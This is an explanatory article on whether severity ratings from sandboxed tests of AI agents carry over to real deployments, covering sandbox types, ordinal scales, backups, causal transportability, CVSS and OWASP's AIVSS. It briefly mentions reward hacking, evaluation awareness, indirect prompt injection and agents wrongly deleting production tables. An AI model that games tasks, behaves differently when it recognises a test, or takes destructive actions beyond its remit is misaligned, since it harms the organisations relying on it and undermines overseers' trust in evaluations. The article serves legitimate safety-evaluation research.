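# Whether harm severity judged in sandboxed tests of AI agents carries over to real deployments

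## What a severity rating in a sandbox measures

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and change records on someone's behalf. Developers and researchers usually test an agent before giving it access to real systems, using a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agent's actions from having any effect outside the test. Many testers record whether the agent did something harmful and rate how severe the harm was. The test harms nobody, so the rating has to refer to harm in some other setting, and testers do not always specify which.

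Suppose an agent assigned to tidy a database deletes a table of customer orders that it should have kept. In a test container, a package of software that testers start for one run and then discard, the orders are invented and the next run begins with a fresh copy of the table.

The table could also be lost at a company that keeps backups and has practised restoring them. Someone notices, an administrator restores it, and staff spend part of a day re-entering the orders that arrived after the last backup.

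The same cleanup could also happen at a company where the credential the agent used on the table also gives access to the backups. If the cleanup deleted the backups too, the company would have nothing to restore from, and only luck would prevent that.

A grader who saw only the deletion command would have to give it the same rating, say "severe", wherever it ran. As a description of the loss, "severe" is false for a sandbox container, probably too strong for a company with tested backups, and about right for a company whose backups are exposed. The rating makes more sense as a claim that a deletion like this could do great harm in some plausible workplace. How much anyone can learn from it then depends on how closely their own workplace resembles the one imagined.

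### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, define an agent as a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on what they return. For each tool call, the model produces the name of a tool and its arguments (delete, this table), and the surrounding software, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the request and returns a reply. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model together. This matters for severity because a harness can hold a deletion until a person approves it.

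The guide uses "trajectory", "transcript" and "trace" for the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the tool calls and the model's reasoning. The outcome is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its trajectory by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader, which can be code, a language model or a person, may score either one. Trajectory graders can catch an attempt that failed, and outcome graders can confirm that the table is missing, but neither measures what the missing table would have cost a business.

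### Three kinds of test setting

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox broadly, as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk. This includes environments ranging from pure simulation to supervised trials in the real world. For agents that work on computers, sandboxes differ mostly in what happens after the agent makes a tool call.

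In an emulated environment, a language model makes up the tools' replies, so no real software runs and no real state changes. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, an auditor model makes up tools and simulates their results, and a judge model scores the finished transcript. If the agent under test deletes a table, the auditor writes a believable confirmation. This approach is cheap and flexible, since a researcher can test an agent on a payment system without owning one. But it leaves out what real software would have done with the request, such as refusing it because other tables depend on this one, or copying the deletion to a second server. Whether a backup exists also depends on whether the auditor model mentions one.

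Companies build similar screens for their own products. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes one at the digital bank Nubank, where customer-service agents see the live tool definitions but the tools that would change records return synthetic responses. The simulation deliberately stops at the tool call, which suits a team looking for malformed calls. But it is a poor basis for judging how much harm an error would do, because that depends entirely on what happens after a real call runs.

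Other testers run real software in a container. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a working shell, a file system and local copies of websites. Here the deletion really removes the table, and code can check that it has gone. But the container has no organization around it. No colleague is working on the data, no invoice depends on it, and often nobody has set up a backup routine. Testers can therefore overrate a deletion that a company would quickly reverse from its backups, and underrate a privacy breach because there are no customers for it to affect. Singh and colleagues list the loss of physical, legal, identity, privacy and security consequences as the typical failure of agent sandboxes. They also warn against treating repeatability as a substitute for a match with the real setting.

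Testers can also replay recorded use by cutting a real conversation or work session at some point and having a new model continue from there. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this method, developed at OpenAI. Everything before the cut is real, but the new model cannot safely act on the live systems, so the test either ends after one response or continues with simulated tools. Testers can therefore use replay to estimate how often a behaviour will occur in realistic work, but not to observe its later effects, such as what happens when someone needs a table that the model deleted.

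### Severity, likelihood and loss

Severity is how bad an outcome is if it happens, and risk combines severity with likelihood. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk this way, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* puts likelihood on one axis of a grid and severity on the other. A precaution can reduce either likelihood or severity without changing the other. If a company makes its agent ask before deleting anything, the loss of the orders table becomes less likely, whereas testing its backups makes that loss less serious.

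Severity can mean either potential severity or realized loss. Potential severity is the harm an action could credibly have caused, whether or not it did. Realized loss is what someone actually lost because of the action, after any recovery. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* draws a related distinction between an AI incident, in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. It gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. The risk from an agent's action similarly depends on the deployment context, which consists of backups, permissions, review steps, dependent systems and the people involved.

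Sandboxed actions cause no real loss by design, so a sandbox rating can only describe potential severity. The grader has to supply a deployment context, written or imagined. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argues that nobody can sort uncertain consequences into severity categories objectively, and that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings. In the orders table example, two careful graders could disagree because one pictures the company with tested backups and the other pictures the company with exposed ones.

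Potential severity is still worth rating. The company whose exposed backups survived by luck had a small realized loss, but it has a very good reason to change its credentials. It would miss that reason if it judged the deletion by the realized loss alone. However, a rating of potential severity is a poor estimate of the average realized loss, and it misleads readers who treat it as one.

### Why severity levels cannot be averaged like money

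Most severity ratings are ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) gives a typical scale for agents, running from L0 to L6. At L2, the agent has completed a reversible action that affects only the current user. At L3, the action is irreversible but still affects only that user. At L4, the effect reaches another party or shared state, and at L5, the action expands someone's privileges. L6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions. The increase in harm from L2 to L3 need not equal the increase from L4 to L5, in dollars or any other unit.

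The classic treatment of measurement scales is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the psychologist Stevens. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, remains equally valid under any relabelling that preserves the order. The mean, however, depends on the labels, and Stevens warns that means on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps between values are unequal. Counts of pennies, by contrast, can be added and divided because twice the number is twice the amount.

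Averaging severity levels can make the more harmful agent look safer. Suppose agent A reaches L3 in each of four runs, while agent B reaches L2 in three runs and L5 in the fourth. The mean level is 3 for A and 2.75 for B, so A looks slightly worse. But if an L2 event costs $10, an L3 event $100 and an L5 event $100,000, agent A costs $100 a run and agent B about $25,000. The median, which Stevens allows for ordinal data, also makes A look worse, because it ignores the single run that did nearly all the damage. The safest summary is a count of runs at each level. Owiredu-Ashley mostly reports results that way, but the paper also measures the average number of levels by which its AI judges' ratings differ from the reference rating, which treats every step between levels as equal.

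Stevens noted that researchers who averaged ordinal data often got useful results, and he doubted that outlawing the practice would serve any good purpose. Averaging seems safer where the steps between ratings are roughly even than where losses range from a scratch file to a company's only copy of its orders.

A finer scale has the same problem. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a judge to score computer-using agents from 0 to 100. The judge is told to consider reversibility, scope and the components affected, but the anchor points mostly describe how fully the agent carried out the harmful behaviour, with 50 for partial and 100 for full and unambiguous. On those anchors, an agent that deletes all of a trivial folder could outscore one that deletes half of the payroll.

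Combining severity levels with frequency levels can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) takes an example from Cox and colleagues in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating. The small leak is rated negligible in severity and medium in risk, while the large one is rated high in risk. Yet the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. An agent that keeps corrupting single records could be underrated in the same way. The UK Ministry of Defence guidance allows one matrix to cover different kinds of loss if assessors can convert them all to a common measure, such as money, but sandbox ratings seldom come with such a conversion.

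### What recovery depends on

A backup is a copy of data that an organization keeps so it can restore the original. A snapshot records the state of a file, disk or database at one moment. Snapshots are quick to make, but they are often stored on the same system as the original and can be lost with it. The retention period is how long the organization keeps a copy, so a deletion is permanent if nobody notices it before that period ends. Restore time is how long the system takes to work again from the start of recovery. Any data that people entered after a copy was made is missing from that copy.

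Reversibility is the extent to which someone can restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever took the action must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first requirement but fail the other two. If a customer has already read that the shop has no record of the purchase and has bought elsewhere, restoring the orders table from a backup doesn't undo that.

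Restoring something exactly as it was can also do damage. As Waghmare and Sufi point out, putting back a saved copy of a file can erase work that a colleague did after the agent's edit.

Reversibility and severity are separate questions. People can suffer serious harm even if someone later compensates them for it, and the permanent loss of a temporary file may hurt nobody. One program sorts an agent's proposed tool calls by how far someone could undo them, but it does not make the backups, which the deployment has to supply. The same delete command can therefore be reversible at one company and permanent at another.

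An agent's mistake can affect anything its credentials give it access to, a range engineers call the blast radius. Wang and colleagues give the example of a software project whose test suite shares the live production database. Running the tests is an ordinary step in fixing a bug, but an agent that does so in this project wipes real records. They call this kind of circumstance a hazard and advise builders to keep production credentials out of the agent's reach.

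### Whether the cost carries over, and whether the rate does

Let the action rate r(a) be how often an agent takes an action of kind a per task in a given deployment, and let c(a) be the average actual loss each time. The expected loss per task is the sum of r(a) × c(a) over all the kinds of action that matter. A sandbox test estimates r(a) from the agent's behavior in the sandbox, and it provides a severity rating in place of c(a).

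One question is whether an action that graders call severe in a test would do serious harm in deployment. That depends on backups, permissions and the rest of the deployment context. The other is whether the agent takes the action as often in deployment as it did in the test. That depends on the tasks people give it and the opportunities to misbehave that they leave open. It may also depend on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Emulated tests can be easy to recognize. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how hard it is to tell Petri's transcripts from real use, in audits for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the literal wording of a task but defeats its purpose. Using real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average score on this measure from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the models hacked.

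Evidence about what agents do does not establish how severe the consequences would be in deployment. Wang and colleagues run agents in a rebuilt incident and in a matched control, a copy of the test without the suspected cause of harm. If the harm appears only in the rebuilt incident, they have good evidence of what leads agents to it, but not of how much a company would lose. An agent could delete tables exactly as often at work as it did in testing, and its users might need only a few afternoons to restore them. Another agent could delete tables only once in a year, but at a company where it could also reach the backups, and the data might be lost for good.

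## When a rating can carry over, in theory

Multiplying an action rate by an average loss hides the difference between a company that restores its orders table in an afternoon and one that never recovers it. To distinguish these cases, let L(a, c) be the loss from action a in deployment context c. A sandbox rating is a judgment of L(a, c₀), where c₀ is the context the grader has in mind. Anyone who applies that rating to their own company assumes that L(a, c) is close to L(a, c₀), or at least that actions rank in the same order by loss in both contexts.

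### The three inputs to expected loss

Let P(c) be the share of an agent's tasks that take place in context c, and let r(a, c) be the agent's action rate there. The expected loss per task is

Σ P(c) × r(a, c) × L(a, c),

summed over all contexts and all kinds of action. So a forecast needs to know how often each context occurs, how often the agent takes each action in it, and what the action costs there.

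Of these, a sandbox gives direct evidence only about the action rate, and only for the contexts that testers reproduce. It gives no evidence about P(c), because testers choose scenarios for convenience or difficulty and have no reason to match the mix of contexts in deployment. Testers judge the severity of the harm for one context.

Some published scores apply that one judgment to every deployment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on two benchmarks and gives each a safety score. A language model checks every task for violations, such as exposing personal data or running a destructive command. Each task with violations is weighted by its most severe one, at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is one minus the product of the share of tasks with violations and the average weight of those tasks.

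The weights stay the same wherever the agent will work. They also count four low-severity violations as equal to one high-severity violation, so an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe, but averaging within the safety score can hide one too.

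### When the ranking of actions survives

Many users of a rating only want to know which of two actions to guard against first, so they need the order to carry over but not the dollar figures. The order carries over only if costs in the new context are an increasing function of costs in the old one, with the same function for every action. The ranking stays the same if a company is ten times larger and every mistake costs ten times as much, or if small losses double and large ones grow a hundredfold. In Stevens's terms, the new context has only relabelled an ordinal scale. If even one pair of actions switches order, no increasing function can relate the old costs to the new ones.

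Two actions can swap places in a severity ranking when a context changes the harm from one but not the other. Backups make a deletion less harmful but do nothing about a leak, because nobody can take back a file that a stranger has copied. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve researchers, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), make the general point that protections against agents' mistakes are not interchangeable, since an organization cannot substitute capacity for human review for the capacity to reverse actions. They model severity as the size of the harm times one minus its recoverability. Recoverability is the chance that someone notices in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair the damage.

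A simple example, with invented numbers, shows the order flipping. Suppose a deletion costs the company its downtime plus the chance of a failed restore times the value of the data:

L(delete, c) = hours down × cost per hour + (1 − restore chance) × value of data.

Both companies below have data worth $200,000 and lose $1,000 for every hour they are down. A leak of that data costs either company $50,000.

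| Company (illustrative) | Restore chance | Hours down | Cost of deletion | Cost of leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested backups | 99% | 2 | $4,000 | $50,000 |
| Exposed backups | 10% | 48 | $228,000 | $50,000 |

A grader picturing the first company would correctly rate the leak as much worse than the deletion. If the second company followed that ranking, it would protect itself first against the smaller of its two problems. The chance that a restore works can reverse the ranking by itself. With two hours of downtime, the leak and the deletion cost the same when restores work 76% of the time, and the deletion costs more when they work less often. Slow recovery also raises the cost of the deletion, which reaches exactly $50,000 when restores work 99% of the time but take 48 hours.

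Grading both actions "severe" would avoid ranking them in the wrong order, but it would hide a 57-fold difference in the loss the deletion causes. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) quotes Cox on this problem in risk matrices, which can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes.

Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the harm from an unsafe action depends on context, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the same failure mode can justify very different controls in two deployments.

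The ranking of agents can change even when the ranking of actions stays the same. Suppose the grader imagines a setting where a misfiled record costs $100 and a deleted table costs $500. Per thousand tasks, one agent misfiles ten records, which costs $1,000, and a second agent deletes one table, which costs $500. At a company where a misfiled record still costs $100 but a deleted table costs $50,000, deletion is still the worse action, but the second agent now costs fifty times as much as the first instead of half as much.

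Multiplying an average rate by an average cost can also give the wrong answer, because rate and cost may rise together. Say an agent does half its work at each of the companies in the table. It deletes a database table once per thousand tasks at the first and three times per thousand at the second, where looser permissions give it more opportunities. The average rate times the average cost is $232 per task. Multiplying rate by cost at each company and then averaging the results gives $344 per task, nearly 50% more.

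Nagaraj and Lee call this wrong-way risk, a banking term for exposure that grows as a borrower's ability to pay falls. In their account, the common cause is an attacker, who can induce harmful actions, suppress detection and widen the agent's permissions at once. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. Attacks triggered 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. They chose the parameters for illustration, so these figures show how the effect works but do not estimate its size at any real bank.

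### Which differences data can correct

Researchers in other fields have long had to apply results from one setting to another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out the conditions for transportability, which means applying a causal effect found by experiment in one population to a second population that researchers can only observe.

Their first example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that estimates a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, researchers can take the Los Angeles effects and weight them by New York's ages:

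P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z).

x is the treatment, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. do(x) means that experimenters assigned the treatment rather than observing who chose it. Using the formula doesn't require a second trial.

The adjustment is easy to calculate, but the assumption behind it may be hard to justify. In a second example, the researchers have no record of age and use language skill as a stand-in, and skill levels differ between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment if the age distributions are the same and New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, but it needs adjusting if skill differs because age does. The recorded data could look the same in both cases, so researchers have to know why the cities differ as well as how much.

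Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a selection diagram, which shows causes and effects and has a marker pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. Leaving out a marker assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. Reweighting works if the researchers have measured a suitable set of variables that blocks every path from the markers to the outcome. It fails if a marker points directly at the outcome, because there is no variable between them to measure. If every variable has a marker, the experiment provides no information about the second setting.

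In the deletion case, x is the deletion, z is the backup arrangement and y is the loss. Suppose testers could stage deletions at companies with each arrangement and measure the losses. In their test, 90% of companies have tested backups and 10% have exposed ones, compared with 40% and 60% in the field. With the illustrative costs from the table, the average deletion costs $26,400 in the test and $138,400 in the field. Testers would only need to survey backups in the field to correct the test figure. Security teams make a similar adjustment for their own systems when they use published scores from CVSS, a common severity scale for software flaws.

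A difference in how often agents delete things doesn't invalidate this inference. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that researchers can ignore a marker that points only at the treatment, because random assignment already removes other influences on who gets treated. This is the formal reason for studying how much harm a deletion causes separately from how often deletions happen.

Other differences are harder to correct. A settings page that reads "backups enabled" may be a stand-in, as language skill is. At one company it means staff practise restores every month, and at another it means a nightly job nobody has checked in years. Harm measured at the first company with backups enabled would then mislead the second.

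Reweighting also requires testers to report results separately for each backup arrangement, and summaries often omit this detail. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. The median change in a model's average score was under one percentage point. Scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points, but the rises and falls mostly cancelled out.

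The most serious obstacle is that an ordinary container has no company relying on its data, so the mechanism that turns missing data into a loss is absent. The diagram shows this as a marker pointing directly at the loss. A survey of backups cannot fill this gap, because the test never produced any losses.

There is still a way round, which is to split the path in two. Let w be the data that the deletion destroys. The sandbox can show which data a command destroys under given permissions, and the company's own records of past outages can show what losing such data costs. One of Pearl and Bareinboim's formulas joins the two parts:

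P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | w) × P*(w | do(x)).

This works only if the deletion does all its harm through the missing data. That assumption fails if, say, customers forgive a broken disk more readily than an AI agent's mistake. There also can't be a hidden factor that affects both the cost and either what the agent deletes or what data disappears. An understaffed IT department could easily be such a factor. And the sandbox has to match the company's software and permissions closely enough for the same command to destroy the same data.

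Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis because they allow every variable to modify the effect. Stronger assumptions would permit more transfers. When an effect can't be transferred exactly, the data may still narrow it to a range. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls a target effect partially transportable if the data confine its probability to an interval narrower than 0 to 1. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) applies the idea to a classifier's worst-case performance in a new setting. *Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023) works out how far the transfer assumptions would have to be wrong before an effect changed sign.

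A company can sometimes rank two harms without exact figures if it knows their ranges. Suppose a company with the same data and hourly costs as before knows only that its restores work at least 80% of the time and take at most four hours. A deletion then costs it at most $44,000, so the $50,000 leak is worse.

### The AI Sandboxes framework

Drawing a selection diagram takes causal knowledge that a testing team may not have. Singh and colleagues offer a coarser check in *AI Sandboxes*. They describe a sandbox as a list of eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). For a test of the database agent, these would be:

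- U, the system under test, here the agent and its harness
- E, the environment, here the container and its invented orders
- B, the boundary that keeps commands from reaching anything outside
- C, the inputs and disturbances that testers can vary, such as the agent's instructions
- M, the monitors that record what it does
- I, the means of intervening, such as stopping a run
- A, the records that testers preserve
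- R, the remaining risk, which here includes everything about a real company's backups

The records describe what happened inside the sandbox, so applying them to deployment requires six kinds of assumption. Fidelity assumptions concern how well the test represents the parts of the world that matter, such as whether the container's database behaves like the live one. Coverage assumptions concern which situations the testers ran, and observability assumptions concern what the monitors could have missed. Containment assumptions concern limits on the harm the test itself could do. Transfer assumptions justify extending the results to the target setting, and governance assumptions identify who reviews the records and how the records inform decisions. A severity rating depends most on the fidelity and transfer assumptions, which are the hardest of the six to support when the test runs in a container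 with no organization around it.

Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions, including observability, reproducibility and containment. The grades are Absent, Weak, Moderate and Strong, and an unclear case counts as Absent when someone wants to rely on it. Each grade is relative to a particular claim. For a claim D, the assessor lists the dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument, and the claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade among them:

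cap(D) = the minimum grade over all dimensions necessary to D.

The rule has a precedent in a standard for judging simulations, which NASA wrote after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and issued in 2008. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, explains that assessors score a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including its agreement with real data and the qualifications of the people running it. The overall score is the lowest of the eight. Early drafts used a weighted average, but NASA switched to the minimum during the final review. NASA's rule is less flexible than the one in *AI Sandboxes* because all eight factors count, whatever the claim.

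In one worked example, Singh and colleagues assess the claim that a tool-using agent is safe to use with real accounts because it has a high task success rate in WebArena, a set of self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools that keep track of state. A fixed set of tasks with complete trajectories can earn Strong grades for observability and reproducibility. But there is no evidence that permission controls would contain an agent with authority over real accounts, so the grade for containment is Absent.

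Two more grades are Weak if the tests leave out irreversible calls to outside services and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The cap is therefore Absent, and running more tasks of the same kind would not raise it. The tests can support only the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with the authority it has in the sandbox. The researchers used their own judgment to grade a described set-up and ran no new experiment.

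### Whether the weakest-link rule is too strict

The minimum grade is clearly a poor way to compare tests, because one gap can cancel a lot of good evidence. Suppose two testing programs both failed to examine permission controls, but one tested prompt injection thoroughly and the other ignored it. Both would get a cap of Absent. Singh and colleagues and NASA both keep the separate grades for this reason, and the NASA standard makes them its primary focus.

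A cap of Absent limits what someone may conclude from the evidence so far. It is also easy to misread as a finding of danger, but the company may have excellent permission controls that nobody has tested. Singh and colleagues state that the cap is neither a probability of safety nor a lower bound on the system's reliability.

Much of the apparent strictness disappears when someone argues for the claim in a different way. Reynolds calls direct evidence from the target setting a "replacement" when it makes an earlier inference unnecessary. A law firm that checks a sample of its own finished memos doesn't need to prove that a benchmark predicts their quality. Similarly, a company that deletes a copy of its orders table and restores it within two hours learns something about its own L(delete, c) without using the sandbox. Its claim then no longer depends on the evidence about recovery that the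 sandbox lacks.

Safeguards can have a similar effect. If the agent's credentials cannot delete the table, the claim that the table is safe from the agent depends much more on the permissions than on the agent's behavior. Singh and colleagues allow for this, but they require separate evidence that the safeguard works. They also warn that a safety claim still depends on the system's behavior if the safeguard and the system it guards can fail together, for example because they rely on the same faulty sensor.

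The weakest-link rule is sometimes too lenient. Reynolds describes a hypothetical legal assistant whose underlying model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly, while reviewing lawyers catch 99% of its invented citations. Both results are sound, but the assistant also omits an important case on 20% of requests. Neither study measured these omissions, so a fifth of the final memos are still defective. The rule works only if the studies together cover every necessary dimension. An assessor who listed missing cases as one of those dimensions would catch the problem, but the rule provides no way to identify which dimensions are necessary.

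Taking the minimum also ignores how small doubts add up. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building structured safety arguments, multiplies the confidence in each supporting claim when the claims are independent. Six claims at 90% each then give about 53% overall, while the minimum is still 90%. Multiplying requires reliable percentages, though, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can assign them. An ordinal cap avoids false precision but misses the accumulated doubt. Singh and colleagues accept that even a full set of Strong grades does not prove that the evidence is sufficient when taken together.

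The rule seems about right for severity ratings. Whether a deletion would cost a particular company more than a leak depends on the company's chance of restoring the data, and in the illustrative example, changing that number alone reverses the answer. A container test with no backup routine provides no evidence about that chance, so it is fair to cap the evidence for the cost claim at Absent, however many times the testers ran the agent. The same test could still be Strong evidence that the agent issues the deletion command under the testers' instructions. An afternoon spent on a restore drill would do more to support the cost claim than another thousand runs.

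## How security, medicine and aviation adjust severity to circumstances

Few companies will run a restore drill for every action an agent might take, so for most actions they will start from somebody else's severity rating and adjust it by judgment. Security teams already do this with software flaws. Hospitals and airlines face a related problem when staff have to decide how seriously to take an error or near miss that harmed nobody.

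### One software flaw at two organizations

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns it, separates base metrics, which describe the flaw itself, from environmental metrics, which describe one organization's use of the software. Whoever maintains the software usually publishes the base score. The organization using it is supposed to add the environmental metrics, because it can best judge what an attack would do to its own systems. A third group, the temporal metrics, covers things that change over time, such as whether a patch exists. The example below does not use them.

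Suppose a web application has a flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account delete all its records. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, a scorer chooses a value for each metric and looks up its published weight. When the damage stays within one system, the formula is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

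Base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

The attack works over the Internet (0.85), is simple to carry out (0.77), requires only a basic account (0.62) and needs no help from another user (0.85). Exploitability is therefore 2.84. The attack destroys the integrity of the data (0.56), but it leaks nothing (0) and leaves the application running (0), so impact is 3.60. The total of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5, which is "Medium".

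For the environmental score, an organization can replace any base value with one that fits its own set-up. It can also multiply each kind of impact by 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on how much that kind of loss would matter to it. An online shop that keeps its orders in the application would use 1.5 for integrity, because FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* recommends a high integrity requirement for systems that hold monetary transactions. A second organization that uses the application only for canteen menus would choose 0.5. Its application runs on an internal network that nobody can reach from the Internet, so the guide also lets it lower the attack vector from 0.85 to 0.62.

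| Score | Exploitability | Impact | Total, rounded up | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.84 | 3.60 | 6.5 | Medium |
| Online shop | 2.84 | 5.39 | 8.3 | High |
| Canteen menus | 2.07 | 1.80 | 3.9 | Low |

The same flaw is now high severity in one place and low in another, which seems right. The shop's score is well above the base score, even though FIRST says the base score assumes the reasonable worst case across different environments. A reader who treats a published base score as an upper limit could therefore underrate a flaw.

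The adjustment works less well for the two companies in the earlier examples, one with tested backups and the other with exposed ones. Both would get 8.3 because both keep order records. Under the guide's advice, the integrity requirement depends on how much the accuracy of the data matters, not on whether anyone could restore it. The availability requirement does depend on how soon an organization needs a system back and whether a duplicate could take over. But FIRST counts the deletion of files as a loss of integrity only, since the service keeps running, so the availability impact is zero and stays zero however high the availability requirement is set.

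An analyst at the company with tested backups could get around this by arguing that a deletion there has no direct, serious effect and lowering the integrity impact from high to low, which would reduce the score to 5.0. The argument is reasonable, because the specification says organizations should use these replacement values to represent their mitigations, but it still depends on one analyst's opinion of what counts as serious.

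FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, published in 2023, introduces labels that distinguish a base-only score (CVSS-B) from one that includes environmental metrics (CVSS-BE). Scorers now rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems, which would help in scoring an agent that deletes something on one system and so breaks an invoicing program on another.

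FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for version 4.0 sets blank environmental metrics to the highest severity, whereas version 3.1 gave a blank requirement the middle weight of 1. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also includes a Recovery metric, which is the closest CVSS comes to recording tested backups, but it is a supplemental metric and does not affect the score.

### How consistently people score, and how often they adjust

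*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on consistency. The researchers surveyed 196 people who use CVSS, each of whom scored four flaws from a set of eight. They looked closely at three metrics that experienced scorers had described as troublesome. One of these, Scope, records whether the damage reaches beyond the system with the flaw. Participants split about 60% to 40% on Scope for every flaw where the researchers examined it. Agreement was always below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

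Individual participants were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity rating. Wunder and colleagues cite a survey by Holm and Afridi (2015), in which 38% of evaluations differed in severity from those in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

These figures probably overstate disagreement about CVSS as a whole, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose difficult metrics. But they also chose metrics that depend relatively little on context, and left the impact metrics for later. Participants commented 67 times that they lacked the context to rate impact, compared with 20 times for the three chosen metrics combined. Impact is the part of CVSS that most resembles a severity rating for an agent's action, so the study gives little reason to expect raters to agree on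 such ratings.

When asked what the availability metric covers, 57% of participants included the availability of data, and only 38% gave the official answer, the performance and operation of the component. Someone who included data might well score the deletion in the example as a high loss of availability as well as integrity. That would raise the base score from 6.5 to 8.1, and the rating from Medium to High, even if everyone agreed about what the attacker did.

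Of the participants, 55% reported using the optional scores at work, and 70% wanted to adapt the base score with at least one of them. The 55% covers temporal and environmental scores together, so the share who adjust for their own environment may be lower. The participants were also volunteers, recruited partly through security mailing lists and news sites, who may be more diligent than average. *CVSSv4 is Coming*, from the security vendor Tenable, says organizations rarely apply the extra metrics, but it gives no figures. Either way, many organizations seem to act on a score that someone else produced for no particular environment.

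### OWASP's scale for AI agents

The security non-profit OWASP has extended CVSS to AI agents in a system called AIVSS. In version 0.8, an assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score for a flaw and adds an "uplift" for features of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful. There are ten of these features, including autonomy, the power of the agent's tools and its memory across sessions. Each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The formulas are:

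Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier reflects whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, and is 0.97 by default. The mitigation factor is 1 when safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 when partial and 0.67 when strong.

Deployment context affects the overall score mainly through the ten features and the mitigation factor. An agent scores 1 for autonomy if it can act without human approval in production or critical systems, and 0.5 if it can do so only in sandboxes or other non-critical settings. This difference changes the overall score very little, even though it looks like exactly the adjustment that a sandbox rating needs.

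In one of OWASP's examples, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts down a city's water supply. The CVSS score is 6.9, the ten features add up to 7.5, and the final AIVSS score is 9.2, or "Critical". If the agent could act alone only in a sandbox, its autonomy score would fall to 0.5 and its AIVSS score to 9.0, which is still "Critical". Halving the score for its tools as well would bring the AIVSS score to 8.9. The ten features alone therefore hardly distinguish a sandboxed test from a real shutdown, though an assessor could also lower the CVSS score because no real water is involved.

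The mitigation factor has more influence. With strong safeguards, the water plant's score would fall to 6.1, or "Medium". Assessors apply the factor to each flaw separately, so a company with tested backups could use 0.67 for deletions and keep 1 for leaks. That could reverse which flaw ranks as more severe, as in the earlier example. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak safeguards unless they can show that theirs work, which is a sensible default for a company that has not tested its backups.

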